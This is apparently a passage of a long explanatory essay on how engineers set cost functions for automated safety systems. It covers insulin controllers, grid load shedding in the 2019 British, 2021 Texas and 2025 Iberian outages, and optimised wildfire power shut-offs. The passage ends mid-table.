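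Many insulin controllers use model predictive control. At each glucose reading, every few minutes, the controller predicts how glucose would change over the next few hours under different series of doses and finds the series with the lowest total cost. It delivers only the first dose, then repeats the calculation at the next reading. ACAS X instead looks up answers computed beforehand, but people set the costs in advance for both systems.

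Ravi Gondhalekar, Eyal Dassau and Francis Doyle published one such controller in 2016. Its objective has the form

total cost = Σ (distance of predicted glucose from the target zone)² + Σ [R_up × (insulin above the usual rate)² + R_down × (insulin below the usual rate)²].

R_up and R_down are separate weights. Making R_up much larger than R_down penalizes adding insulin much more than cutting it, so the controller can stop the pump when it predicts low glucose without overreacting to high glucose.

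The pivotal trial of a different controller, Control-IQ, indicates the size of the benefit. Sue Brown and colleagues published it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. They randomly assigned 168 people aged 14 to 71 to use either Control-IQ or a pump and sensor without it for six months. The share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61% to 71% in the Control-IQ group and stayed at 59% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 14), or about 2.6 hours a day. The Control-IQ group also spent 0.88 percentage points less time below 70 mg/dL, or about 13 minutes a day.

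The system thus reduced both harms at once, which would not be expected from changing the weights alone. Most of the improvement probably came from more frequent and better-informed dosing. One person in the automated group had ketoacidosis, and nobody in either group had severe low glucose.

Ordinary use has given similar results. In 2021 Marc Breton and Boris Kovatchev reported on 9,451 people who had used the same system for a year. Their median time in the target range rose from about 64% to 74%, and time below 70 mg/dL stayed at around 1%. The study had no comparison group and left out people who gave up on the system within the year, so it is weaker evidence than the trial.

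### Wrong models and missing costs

A cost function computed in advance is inadequate when its model of people's behaviour is wrong. In 2012, ACAS X gave 38% more advisories than TCAS to aircraft approaching parallel runways. Pilots on such approaches deliberately fly close together and stay on their own paths. The optimisation was correct for its model, but the model assumed that the aircraft might turn towards each other at random. The engineers fixed this by adding a separate table for these approaches, which pilots can apply to an aircraft they select.

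An insulin controller has the same weakness. If a user eats without announcing the meal, the controller detects it only when glucose rises, after the best time for a dose has passed. If the user then goes for a run, the extra insulin may lower glucose much further than the model predicts. The controller can correct its predictions with each new reading, but it can't remove insulin it has already delivered.

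This approach also fails when an outcome is assigned no cost. The five quantities in the ACAS X table don't include height above the ground, so using the table alone could produce an advisory to descend into the ground. To prevent this, the engineers designed the system so that during flight it adds an infinite cost to descend advisories below about 1,000 feet. The omission behind the disruptive climbs and descents in the first three versions was less obvious, and the engineers noticed those maneuvers only because they had chosen to measure them.

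The cost function still omits the number of people at risk, so a near-collision costs 1 whether the other aircraft is an airliner with 300 people aboard or a light aircraft with one. This matters little when a single manoeuvre protects everyone in both aircraft. But when several aircraft are nearby, advice that reduces the danger from one can increase the danger from another, and the system compares those risks without regard to how many people each one threatens.

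## Disconnecting customers to keep a power grid running

The relays that protect a power grid disconnect a preset share of demand, measured in megawatts, regardless of how many people are affected or whether the power heats homes or lights a car park. Engineers accept this because there may be only seconds to prevent a collapse, and restarting a collapsed grid takes many hours.

### Why supply must match demand every second

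A grid stores very little electricity. Its main immediate reserve is the energy of motion in the heavy rotors of its generators, which all spin in step. When demand exceeds generation, the rotors give up some of that energy to cover the difference and slow down, and the frequency falls with them. At first it falls at this rate:

rate of fall = normal frequency × shortfall ÷ (2 × stored energy)

ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), the British system operator's account of that day's power cut, puts demand at 29,000 megawatts (MW) and stored energy at about 210 gigajoules, enough to meet that demand for roughly seven seconds. At that level of stored energy, a shortfall of 1,000 MW lowers the frequency by 50 × 1 ÷ (2 × 210) = 0.12 hertz (Hz) per second.

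Low frequency can damage power stations. Engineers design a steam turbine's long blades not to resonate at normal speed, but a few per cent below it the blades can vibrate hard enough to cause fatigue, which accumulates over the turbine's life. The station's pumps and fans also slow down, which can reduce its output when the grid needs more. Owners therefore fit relays that disconnect a generator if the frequency stays too low for too long. Each disconnection enlarges the shortfall for the remaining generators, and more can disconnect until none are left.

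### Shedding load in stages

Automatic load shedding has to stop the fall before generators start to disconnect. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee lists the settings for England and Wales:

| Stage | Frequency (Hz) | Demand disconnected | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.80 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 48.75 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 48.70 | 10% | 20% |
| 4 | 48.60 | 7.5% | 27.5% |
| 5 | 48.50 | 7.5% | 35% |
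| 6 | 48.40 | 7.5% | 42.5% |
| 7 | 48.20 | 7.5% | 50% |
| 8 | 48.00 | 5% | 55% |
| 9 | 47.80 | 5% | 60% |

Until 2007 the stages extended down to 47.0 Hz. Engineers moved them closer together because they feared the last ones would act too late.

Suppose power stations producing 3,500 MW fail on a grid like Britain's in 2019, and 1,000 MW of backup responds at once. The remaining shortfall of 2,500 MW lowers the frequency by 0.30 Hz per second, so it reaches 48.8 Hz after about four seconds. Stage 1 then disconnects 5% of the 29,000 MW of demand, or 1,450 MW, which leaves a shortfall of 1,050 MW. The frequency now falls at 0.125 Hz per second and reaches 48.75 Hz after another 0.4 seconds. Stage 2 disconnects another 1,450 MW. Generation now exceeds demand by 400 MW, so the frequency rises and the other seven stages do not trigger.

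This example assumes that the relays work instantly. In practice, a relay and its circuit breaker take a fraction of a second to disconnect customers, and the delay matters more on a grid with less stored energy. If the grid had only 105 gigajoules, a shortfall of 1,200 MW would lower the frequency by 0.29 Hz per second. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the frequency would pass 48.75 Hz before stage 1 had disconnected anyone. Stage 2 would then cut off another 1,450 MW of customers, although stage 1 alone would have been enough. Grids are losing stored energy as wind and solar farms, which contribute much less of it, replace large turbines.

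### Pricing the power that customers don't get

Load shedding is the last resort. Before that, grid operators use a slower process called dispatch, which decides how much each power station should produce. In American markets a computer typically repeats the calculation every five minutes. It looks for the lowest value of

total cost = Σ (price of each station's power × its output) + VoLL × energy not supplied,

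where VoLL is the value of lost load. With a high VoLL, the computer will pay for very expensive generation before it leaves any demand unmet.

Economists estimate the value of lost load by dividing a firm's output by the electricity it uses, looking at what people spend on backup generators, or asking customers to choose between hypothetical outages with different payments attached. The consultancy London Economics used the last method in 2013 for the British government and the energy regulator, Ofgem. It estimated the value at about £17,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh) for a winter peak, an average of roughly £10,000 for households and £35,000 for small businesses. Those figures are the compensation that customers would accept for an outage, and they would pay far less to avoid one.

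British planners decided how much generating capacity the country should have by comparing the cost of an extra megawatt, about £47,000 a year, with its value, £17,000 for each hour in which it prevented a shortage. The extra megawatt paid for itself only if there were more than 47,000 ÷ 17,000, or about 2.8, such hours a year. The government therefore adopted a standard of three hours of expected shortage a year.

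Official values vary widely, partly because they have different uses. Britain charges companies £6,000 per MWh for their shortfalls while operators are disconnecting customers. Texas used $9,000 in its market until the winter of 2021, and in 2024 its regulator adopted $35,000 for planning.

In the 2019 power cut, relays disconnected 892 MW for at most 45 minutes. That is up to 669 MWh, worth about £11 million at £17,000 per MWh. If covering twice the loss had added only a tenth to the annual cost of backup, which was £270 million in 2018/19, the extra cost over the eleven years since the previous such event would have been about £300 million. By this estimate, occasionally disconnecting a million people costs much less than preventing it.

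The comparison leaves out the chance that load shedding fails. At the same demand and price, a 12-hour national blackout would cost nearly £6 billion. Spending £27 million a year on backup would be worthwhile if it reduced the yearly chance of such a blackout by about 1 in 220. Nobody can measure a probability that small from experience, so whether the backup is worthwhile depends largely on a guess.

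### Surviving any single failure

Besides using the cost function, operators require that the grid keep working after the loss of any one line or generator. Engineers call this the N-1 rule.

Suppose a city uses 1,000 MW. It can import power at £40 per MWh from a distant station, over two lines that can each carry 600 MW, or buy it from a local station at £100 per MWh. Importing everything would cost £40,000 an hour, but if one line failed, the other couldn't carry the whole load. To satisfy the rule, the operator imports 600 MW and buys 400 MW locally, for a total of £64,000 an hour.

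Suppose a line fails once in 10,000 hours, and that without the precaution 400 MW of customers would then lose supply for an hour. At £17,000 per MWh the outage would cost £6.8 million, an average of £680 per hour of operation. The precaution costs £24,000 an hour. A controller that only minimised expected cost would skip the precaution, but the N-1 rule forbids this because it gives preventing the outage strict priority over cost. In this example, the rule would make economic sense only if a line failure did at least £240 million of damage, for instance by triggering further failures that blacked out the whole city for 14 hours.

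The protection also depends on what counts as one failure. The regulator Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) describes a pair of lines near Saltend, in northern England, that connected 969 MW of generation on the day of the power cut. The operator held 1,000 MW of backup, enough to cover that loss alone. But a fault on both lines would also have disturbed the voltage nearby and disconnected small generators, and the faster fall in frequency would have disconnected more. Ofgem puts the total at 1,600 MW or more. When deciding how much backup to hold, the operator's policy was to include losses from the voltage disturbance only in bad weather or when it judged this economic.

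### Who stays connected

When a shortage lasts for hours, operators usually have time to choose who loses power. They tell distribution companies how many megawatts to disconnect, and the companies rotate the outage among circuits so that no group of customers is without power for too long. Each company keeps a list of critical customers, such as hospitals and police stations, and leaves their circuits out of the rotation.

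A single circuit may serve thousands of customers, so everyone who shares one with a hospital usually keeps their power too. This means longer outages for the remaining customers. Suppose a company has 100 equal circuits, of which 30 serve critical customers and 25 are reserved for automatic relays. If the grid operator orders the company to disconnect 20% of demand, it can rotate the outages among the other 45 circuits, each of which is off 44% of the time. If the company exempts ten more circuits, the remaining 35 are each off 57% of the time. If the order then rises to 35% of demand, all 35 must stay off and the company can no longer rotate outages.

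Critical customers have less protection from automatic shedding because it generally can't spare individual sites, so Ofgem expects essential services to have their own backup power. But Ofgem found that the British companies varied widely in how much they considered hospitals and similar sites when choosing circuits for the first stage of shedding. Newcastle airport lost its supply for 18 minutes on 9 August 2019 and asked to join Britain's register of protected sites three days later.

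### Great Britain, 9 August 2019

Britain's scheme disconnects customers in nine stages, accepting short interruptions for some to prevent a national blackout. On 9 August 2019 the first stage worked, and the frequency rose above 48.8 Hz within 0.2 seconds. The scheme did not allow for the many small generators on local circuits, which made the power shortage worse before and after the relays disconnected customers.

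The grid seems to have come close to avoiding this. An offshore wind farm and a steam turbine together lost 981 MW, enough by the formula for falling frequency to lower it by 0.117 Hz per second. Many small generators would disconnect if it fell at 0.125 Hz per second. But the lightning had also disconnected about 150 MW of small generators directly, which brought the rate to 0.135, and another 350 MW or more then disconnected. These rates are approximate because the formula treats the whole country as one machine, but the later group may well have stayed on if the first 150 MW had not been lost.

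Backup stopped the frequency from falling at 49.1 Hz. It was recovering when a gas turbine shut down to protect its pipework from steam pressure. The frequency then fell again, and at 49.0 Hz the grid lost about another 200 MW, probably because small generators' own protection disconnected them. Since 2010, British rules had allowed the larger of these generators to lower the frequency at which they disconnect to 47 Hz, but Ofgem suspects that some owners had never done so.

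Distribution companies counted 892 MW of demand disconnected by the load shedding, but demand on the national network fell by only 350 MW, probably because local generators went offline along with the customers. Ofgem found that some of those generators were under contract to provide backup.

The same conflict between protecting equipment and keeping it running stranded the commuter trains near London. Ofgem reported that a technician had to reset 22 of them. Govia Thameslink Railway, which ran them, told ESO that the trains' specification required them to keep running for short periods at frequencies down to 48.5 Hz. They stopped even though the frequency never fell that far. A software change had also left drivers unable to restart some of the trains themselves.

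The manufacturer started work on a software fix to let drivers recover the trains. The companies that owned the wind farm and the gas-fired station each paid £4.5 million into an energy redress fund. Network companies sped up a programme to make small generators less sensitive to rapid changes in frequency, with a new limit of 1 Hz per second, eight times the old one. Since 2021 the system operator has published a regular assessment that compares the cost of extra backup with the risk it removes, including the risk from small generators disconnecting. Ofgem also asked for a fundamental review of the shedding scheme, including better targeting of non-essential demand.

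### Texas, February 2021

*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), the official inquiry by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the grid reliability body (NERC), describes how an arctic front froze power stations and gas wells. For more than two days, the grid operator, ERCOT, had an average of 34,000 MW of generation unavailable, equal to nearly half of Texas's record winter demand.

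Shortly after midnight on 15 February, the frequency began to fall from its normal 60 Hz. Operators ordered companies to disconnect 1,000 MW of demand at 1:20 a.m. and then another 1,000 MW, but power stations kept failing. Once the frequency fell below 59.4 Hz, the operators had nine minutes before relays would disconnect about 17,000 MW of generators to protect them. The frequency stayed below that level for more than four minutes. Automatic load shedding starts at 59.3 Hz, and the frequency stopped falling just above that. The automatic scheme would therefore have left the grid at a frequency where its generators were minutes from disconnecting, and the operators had to prevent this by ordering more cuts.

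Those cuts reached 20,000 MW that evening and continued for nearly three days. FERC and NERC concluded that the operators were right to order them. The plan behind the orders was based on weighing rotating outages against the collapse of the grid, and it was meant to spare hospitals and other critical customers. But most of the gas production and processing sites that the inquiry surveyed were not on the critical lists. When companies cut power to these sites, less gas reached the power stations, which then generated less electricity, so more cuts were needed.

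It is unclear how much this loop contributed, because the inquiry could not separate gas sites that lost power through load shedding from those that lost it through storm damage. The inquiry calls load shedding only a partial cause of the drop in gas production. Freezing wells and equipment had already reduced the gas supply a week earlier. Across Texas and neighbouring states, freezing directly caused 44% of the generator failures, and gas shortages of all kinds caused 27%. Better lists would have helped but probably would not have prevented the crisis.

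The plan also assumed short outages. The orders to cut power were so large that companies had trouble rotating the outages and had to disconnect some of the circuits reserved for automatic relays. More than 4.5 million people lost power in below-freezing temperatures, some for as long as four days. The city of Denton ran out of gas for its power station and had to cut off nursing homes and water pumps.

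The inquiry counted at least 210 deaths, but the state later raised its total to 246. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that hypothermia and other cold injuries killed 161 people, existing illnesses that got worse killed 25, carbon monoxide killed 19 and fires killed 10. Of the hypothermia victims, 125 were 60 or older. Some of the existing illnesses got worse after an interruption to dialysis or oxygen.

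Load shedding did not cause all of these deaths. The total includes 22 deaths on dangerous roads, and it doesn't separate people whose power the operators cut from those who lost it when ice brought down a line. On the other hand, the state health department, Texas DSHS (2021), explains that the state counted only deaths that a medical certifier had linked to the storm. When the official count was 151, BuzzFeed estimated that the true figure was four or five times higher, as cited by The Texas Tribune (2022).

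A fixed value of lost load doesn't capture this kind of harm. Even if operators had disconnected the full 20,000 MW for all 72 hours, the lost energy would have been worth $13 billion at the $9,000 per MWh then in use. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the economic losses at $80 billion to $130 billion. The newer value of $35,000 per MWh would give about $50 billion, still well below that range. One reason is that the damage from an outage doesn't grow steadily with time. A house without heating is uncomfortable after one hour and can be deadly after two days, so each megawatt-hour lost can do far more harm late in an outage than at the start.

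Texas's Senate Bill 3, enacted in June 2021, requires state agencies to map the electricity supply chain every year, including the gas sites that power stations depend on, and to write rules for designating those sites as critical. A site qualifies only if it is prepared to operate in extreme weather. This condition is sensible because protecting a gas site's circuit from disconnection lengthens the outages for everyone else, with no benefit if the site freezes anyway. The law also requires power stations and the most important gas sites to prepare for cold weather and undergo inspections.

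### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal began with excessive voltage, which load shedding could not correct. ENTSO-E (2026) calls the blackout the first of its kind in Europe. Digital Substation reports that both countries lost their entire supply, more than 31,000 MW in total, after a cascade of about 90 seconds. Restoring it took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

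Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, but voltage varies by location. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that sustains electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Long lines that carry little load produce reactive power, which raises the voltage, and generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. Spanish rules required most wind and solar farms to absorb it in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When their output dropped quickly, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose.

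The final sequence began at 12:32:57, when 355 MW of generation in the Granada area disconnected. More generators then disconnected as their own overvoltage protection acted. Each disconnection worsened the shortage of generation and may also have removed equipment that was absorbing reactive power. The grid collapsed less than half a minute after the sequence began.

By the time the frequency fell far enough to trigger load shedding, there was a shortage of generation that disconnecting customers could reduce, but disconnecting them also tended to raise the voltage. The scheme's designers had weighed customers' supply against the loss of generation and had not included the effect on voltage.

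ENTSO-E (2026) attributes the blackout to many interacting causes. Those listed in ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* include oscillations, gaps in voltage control and differences in how plants regulated voltage. Spain also allowed its 400,000-volt network to run at up to 435,000 volts, compared with 420,000 in most of Europe, so voltage had less room to rise before generators disconnected. World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, a reposted news summary, reports that many small solar installations tripped on high voltage that day, which can happen even when the main network is within its limits.

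Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewables and its plan to close nuclear plants, although the government and some experts rejected the idea that these had made the grid vulnerable. pv Europe's *Expert report identifies causes of Iberian blackout* notes that the early shutdowns mostly involved solar and wind plants. But such plants can control voltage if they have the right equipment and instructions, and Spanish rules hadn't required most of them to. In June 2025 the Spanish regulator approved new rules that let them do so. Meanwhile, the operator kept more conventional power stations running to steady the voltage, at extra cost to customers. The panel's other recommendations include better monitoring and more data sharing between companies.

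### Protecting equipment at the grid's expense

In all three events, protection for individual machines endangered the grid or came close to it. The threshold rule helps to explain why. An owner who chooses a generator's trip setting compares the cost of a damaged machine with the income lost through a needless trip. If damage would cost £50 million and a needless trip would lose £50,000 in sales, the owner should disconnect once the probability of damage exceeds about 1 in 1,000. If the trip might also contribute to a regional blackout, and the expected cost of that is £5 million, the right threshold for society is about 1 in 11. Because the owner does not pay for the blackout, they will tend to choose a setting that is too sensitive.

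Regulators deal with this by requiring generators to stay connected through specified disturbances. The order of the settings matters as much as their values, because load shedding should finish before generators start to disconnect. In Britain, the last stage of load shedding acts at 47.8 Hz, and generators stay connected until 47 Hz. The Texas settings followed this order for a rapid fall in frequency but not for a slow one, because generators could disconnect after nine minutes at a frequency slightly too high to trigger the load-shedding relays. Even under such rules, a turbine that is about to break apart has to stop, whatever the effect on the frequency.

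### Circuits that no longer match the records

Load shedding also becomes inadequate when operators don't know how much power a circuit's customers generate. When engineers designed these schemes, local circuits mostly consumed power, so disconnecting one reliably reduced demand. But if a circuit's customers use 10 MW and their solar panels produce 6 MW, disconnecting it relieves the grid of only 4 MW. If the panels produce 12 MW, disconnecting it makes the shortage 2 MW worse.

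The direction of power flow on a circuit can change within an hour as clouds pass, so a list updated once a year can't reliably show which circuits are exporting. A relay can measure the flow and leave the circuit connected if it is exporting. The network company in South Australia, where rooftop solar is very common, has installed relays that do this. In 2019, most British network companies recorded generation on their networks only every half hour, so Ofgem could not establish with confidence which small generators had disconnected, or why.

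However, measurements of power flow would not have identified the Texas gas sites, because a relay cannot distinguish a compressor that keeps a power station running from any other electric motor. Someone has to know what the compressor does and put it on the list, which requires gas companies, distribution companies and the grid operator to share information. ERCOT had not anticipated the problem, partly because it ordered the cuts while other companies chose which circuits to disconnect.

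## Cutting power to prevent wildfires

Utilities in dry regions sometimes disconnect customers because a live power line can start a wildfire. In California this is called a public safety power shut-off (PSPS). Unlike the load shedding in Texas, which was a response to a power shortage, a PSPS can happen when there is plenty of power.

Most fires started by power lines begin when a branch touches a wire. Current jumps the gap as an electric arc, and sparks fall on dry vegetation. Rhodes, Ntaimo and Roald (2020) explain in *Balancing Wildfire Risk and Power Outages through Optimized Power Shut-Offs* that the wind that pushes branches into wires also makes a fire spread faster. Fires started by power lines are therefore more likely to be destructive. Power equipment accounts for less than 10% of reported ignitions in California but for nine of the state's twenty most destructive wildfires,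 according to *Optimal SVI-Weighted PSPS Decisions with Decision-Dependent Outage Uncertainty* (Greenough, Murakami and colleagues, 2025). In 2018 a line belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the main utility in northern California, started the Camp Fire, which killed 84 people. PG&E filed for bankruptcy and later pleaded guilty to involuntary manslaughter.

Switching off a power line removes the small chance that it will start a catastrophic fire, but makes an outage certain. Suppose a shut-off would leave customers who use 100 MW without power for two days, or 4,800 MWh. The outage would do $43 million of harm at $9,000 per MWh, or $168 million at $35,000 per MWh, the two values of lost load that Texas has used. Suppose also that a catastrophic fire would do $10 billion of damage, roughly what the Camp Fire did to homes alone. The shut-off is worthwhile if the line's chance of starting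 such a fire is above about 1 in 230 at the lower value of lost load, or 1 in 60 at the higher one.

Nobody can observe the fires that a shut-off prevented. After the first major shut-off in northern California, PG&E found at least 100 cases of wind damage along the 25,000 miles of line it had turned off. Any of them could have sparked a fire, but most fires from power lines stay small. PG&E had 57 reportable ignitions in districts with a high fire threat in 2025, and only one burned 10 acres or more, according to its *2025 WMP Annual Implementation Report*.

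### How a utility decides

PG&E has publicly described how it decides when to shut off power. Meteorologists first look for dangerous weather, such as sustained winds above about 20 miles per hour with low humidity and dry vegetation. For each small area in the forecast, models estimate how likely the wind is to cause an ignition and how likely that ignition is to become a catastrophic fire. If the combined likelihood exceeds a set level, the area becomes a candidate for a shut-off. The company can also add areas where an ignition is less likely but simulations show that a fire would spread too quickly for crews to contain. Finally, it compares scores for the expected harm from a fire and from the outage.

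Utilities decide whether to cut power mostly by comparing fire risk with thresholds, and they consider the harm from the outage late in the process. *Machine Learning Guided Optimal Transmission Switching to Mitigate Wildfire Ignition Risk* (Huang, Dilkina and colleagues, 2025) describes turning off any line whose risk exceeds a threshold as common practice. This can leave people with both an outage and a fire. In October 2019, PG&E turned off all the distribution lines in one area but left a high-voltage transmission line on, and that line probably started the Kincade fire.

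The shut-offs that month disconnected almost a million customer accounts at their peak. The company has since tried to make them smaller, but it still uses them. PG&E (2025), reporting on a shut-off from 22 to 24 January, calls shut-offs a necessary tool.

### Fast-trip settings

People have to order a shut-off, usually a day or more ahead, but fast-trip settings automate part of the same trade-off. The California Public Utilities Commission's page *Protective Equipment and Device Settings (PEDS)* describes them as a way to turn off lines automatically when foreign objects strike them.

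The breaker that protects a power line normally waits a moment before tripping when a fault occurs, so that a fuse closer to the fault can blow first and disconnect only a few houses. It also often switches the line back on automatically, because many faults clear by themselves. In dry weather both features increase the risk of fire, because the delay gives an arc time to release more heat and switching the line back on can cause another arc. With fast-trip settings, the breaker opens within about a tenth of a second and stays open until a crew has checked the line.

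This trip setting changes with how much harm a missed action would cause, which the reactor protection in the earlier example could not do. When the vegetation is dry, an undetected fault is much more dangerous, so the utility accepts more needless trips. PG&E's *Installation of Powerline Safety Settings Essentially Complete in High Fire Risk Areas* (2022) distinguishes these settings from shut-offs, which are a last resort when severe weather, such as high winds, is forecast.

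PG&E says its fast-trip settings now protect 44,000 miles of line and 2 million customers. In high-threat districts, lines with the settings had 65% fewer ignitions in 2024 than the average for 2018 to 2020. The settings probably caused much of the drop, but PG&E also cleared trees and replaced equipment over those years, and the weather varied, so the comparison can't isolate the settings' effect. The settings can also miss some faults, such as a broken wire lying on dry ground that draws too little current to detect.

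The cost is more outages. RCRC, which represents California's rural counties, gives these figures from PG&E's reports to the regulator:

| Period | Miles of line covered | Fast-trip outages | Customers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11,500 | about 600 | about 650,000 |
| January to August 2022 | 25,500 | 1,413 | over 1.27 million |

The average outage affected about a thousand customers, far more than a single fuse would have disconnected. In 2024 California's Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety approved PG&E's wildfire plan but listed 15 areas for improvement, including how the company evaluates the safety impacts of its fast-trip settings (Energy Safety, 2024).

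### The optimal shut-off problem

A threshold on fire risk ignores how much power a line carries. Rhodes and colleagues proposed choosing all the lines together, with a cost function that includes both harms. The computer looks for the set of live equipment that gives the highest value of

(1 − α) × power delivered − α × fire risk.

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 only the power matters, and at 1 only the fire risk does.

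The model calculates a line's fire risk by multiplying the fire-map rating of each area the line crosses by a factor for the line's condition, then adding up the results. In the test, an extreme-risk area scores 4, each 10 kilometres of line counts as one area, and lower-voltage lines have a factor of 2 because trees stand closer to them. A 30-kilometre lower-voltage line through extreme-risk areas therefore has a risk of 3 × 4 × 2 = 24. An underground cable has a factor of 0.

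Three separate lines, each the only supply for its customers, show how the weight works. With these numbers, a line is worth keeping on as long as (1 − α) × its load is greater than α × its risk, so the computer turns it off when α exceeds load ÷ (load + risk):

| Line | Fire risk | Load (MW) | Turned off when α exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 20 | 20 ÷ 30 = 0.67 |
| Second | 10 | 5 | 5 ÷ 15 = 0.33 |
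| Third | 2 | 10 | 10 ÷ 12 = 0.83 |

As α rises, the lines go off in the order second, first, third. At α = 0.5, only the second is off, which leaves 30 of the 35 MW connected and cuts the total risk from 22 to 12. A threshold on risk alone could not produce this result, because the first two lines have the same risk and it would turn off both or neither.

Real lines form a network, and the model includes constraints to represent it:

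- A line, generator or customer can be live only if the substation it connects to is live.
- Each generator must stay within its limits.
- No line may carry more than its capacity, and power must divide among the lines roughly as physics dictates.
- The power entering each substation must equal the power leaving it.

These constraints show lines the grid can do without. If the first two lines supplied the same town and the first could carry all 25 MW, turning off the second would remove 10 units of risk without disconnecting anyone.

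Rhodes and colleagues tested the model on a standard 73-bus network (a bus is a point where lines, generators or customers connect) with an invented fire map based loosely on southern California. They compared it with two simpler rules, which turn off every line, or a whole area, above a risk threshold:

| Method | Fire risk | Power delivered (MW) | Power lost (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 746 | 8,550 | 0 |
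| Optimised, medium risk | 320 | 8,540 | 10 |
| Line threshold, medium risk | 333 | 8,220 | 330 |
| Optimised, low risk | 58 | 7,210 | 1,340 |
| Line threshold, low risk | 71 | 6,260 | 2,290 |
| Area threshold | 186 | 5,700 | 2,850 |

The optimised plan removed more than half of the fire risk for a loss of 10 MW. In the low-risk case, it disconnected about 41% less load than the line threshold did (the paper reports 25%, which doesn't match its megawatt figures). It did this by keeping on some risky lines that carried a lot of power and turning off safer ones that carried little.

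Part of this gain comes from giving up the grid's spare lines. The optimised network no longer satisfies the N-1 rule, so one further fault could black out customers the plan had kept connected. Rhodes and colleagues accept this because they consider a possible blackout better than an intentional one. That seems right when it means losing 10 MW rather than 330 MW, but the comparison doesn't include the expected losses from further faults.

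The meaning of α depends on the map. If the map scored its areas 10, 20 and 40 instead of 1, 2 and 4, the same α would turn off many more lines. Rhodes and colleagues therefore don't recommend a value. They compute the best plan for each α from 0 to 1 and let the operator choose one, much as the ACAS X team judged the system's behaviour and then adjusted the costs.

### Faster and more detailed versions

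Deciding which power lines to switch off in a network the size of California's can take a day, which is too slow when the forecast changes daily. Huang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict which lines would stay on. A conventional solver then keeps most of the confident predictions fixed and works out the rest. The researchers used a synthetic copy of the Californian transmission grid, with real fire-risk data from 2020 and 2021.

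Both methods had a 30-minute limit on 54 difficult test days. The score, which is mainly the load lost, averaged 15.1 with the predictions and 29.6 with the solver alone. In 30 minutes, the solver alone did little better than the line-by-line threshold, but with up to 24 hours it found somewhat better plans than the learned method did.

This version replaces α with a cap on the total fire risk. Huang and colleagues set the cap at whatever risk the older threshold method would have left, so that method still determines how much fire risk is accepted. They also took no steps to keep critical customers connected.

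In the models so far, a line is equally risky whether it carries much power or little. But current heats a line, which can make a fault more likely. Raut, Zhao and Moreira (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty*, include this effect. Earlier models assumed that the probability of failure rises in a straight line with the power flow. Raut and colleagues assumed that it stays low up to some level and then jumps. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in a simulator, and tested the result on two local networks over 24 hours. They compared it with a fixed plan based on the straight-line assumption:

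| Network | Line failures, learned | Line failures, fixed plan | Cost, learned | Cost, fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 buses, jump at half of capacity | 0.28 | 0.27 | $1,710 | $1,896 |
| 138 buses, jump at a tenth of capacity | 0.20 | 1.14 | $327,615 | $396,996 |

On the smaller network, the learned controller saved money mainly by switching fewer lines. On the larger one, which represented an extreme fire, it cut off customers at four points so that almost no power had to cross the danger area. The fixed plan left lines running at loads that looked safe under the straight-line assumption but had up to a 90% chance of causing a failure.

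The comparison gives the learned controller an advantage, because it was trained on the failure model used in the test and the fixed plan was not. The controller's cost function is also strange for this purpose, because it includes energy, switching and unserved load but not fire damage. A fire counts only through the power that customers lose when the line fails. Even if the controller's behaviour could be guaranteed, a utility could hardly use it until somebody added fire damage to the cost function.

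### Who loses power

Fire risk depends mainly on terrain, vegetation and the condition of the line, so the same lines tend to be candidates for shut-off in every dangerous spell. In the three-line example, the 5 MW line is always shut off first. It resembles a rural line that runs a long way through dry country to reach few customers. Raut and colleagues cite evidence that shut-offs have unequal effects on medically vulnerable people, low-income households and heavily polluted communities.

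Outages are especially dangerous for people who use medical equipment at home, because a ventilator or an oxygen concentrator may have only a few hours of battery power. Utilities normally warn customers before a planned shut-off, so these people can charge batteries or go somewhere else, but fast-trip outages happen without warning. In 2025 PG&E provided more than 2,100 portable and 1,600 permanent batteries to customers at risk from either kind of outage.

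There is little evidence on how power outages affect health, and little of it concerns shut-offs. Rhodes and colleagues cite a study of the August 2003 blackout in New York City, in which Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that deaths rose by 28%, or about 90 in a city of eight million. At the same rate, a shut-off affecting two million people would kill about 22, roughly a quarter of the Camp Fire's toll. The true figure could be much lower, because New Yorkers had no warning and it was hot. It could also be higher, because the Californian outages of 2019 lasted for days. Either way, a shut-off should be treated as more than an inconvenience.

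Better records may help. According to RCRC, the CPUC now requires the large utilities to report fast-trip and shut-off outages separately and to give more detail about how they affect vulnerable customers. A state bill, SB 292, would also require the CPUC to decide by January 2027 whether its policies should consider outage statistics for individual census tracts, which are areas of a few thousand people, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

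### Fairness weights

Designers can build such differences into the cost function. Rhodes and colleagues' model allows a separate weight for each customer group, so a megawatt for a hospital can count for more than a megawatt elsewhere. In their tests, however, they set every weight to 1.

Greenough and colleagues weight the fire damage instead, using the Social Vulnerability Index (the "SVI" in their title), which American health officials use to rate census tracts on factors such as poverty and disability. They multiply the expected damage from a fire started by a power line by the average index of the tracts the line crosses. They tested the approach on a 24-bus network near Los Angeles, with the same value of lost load for every customer. Their main result, a 1% reduction in average cost, comes from a separate feature that allows for errors in the forecast probability of ignition. They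 plot the cost of reaching each level of weighted fire risk, but do not report which communities would lose power.

Weighting the fire can lead to the opposite decision from weighting the outage. Suppose two lines each have a fire risk of 10 and a load of 10 MW. One crosses and supplies a poor area with an index of 0.9, and the other does the same for a rich area with an index of 0.3:

| What the index multiplies | Poor area off when α exceeds | Rich area off when α exceeds |
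|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
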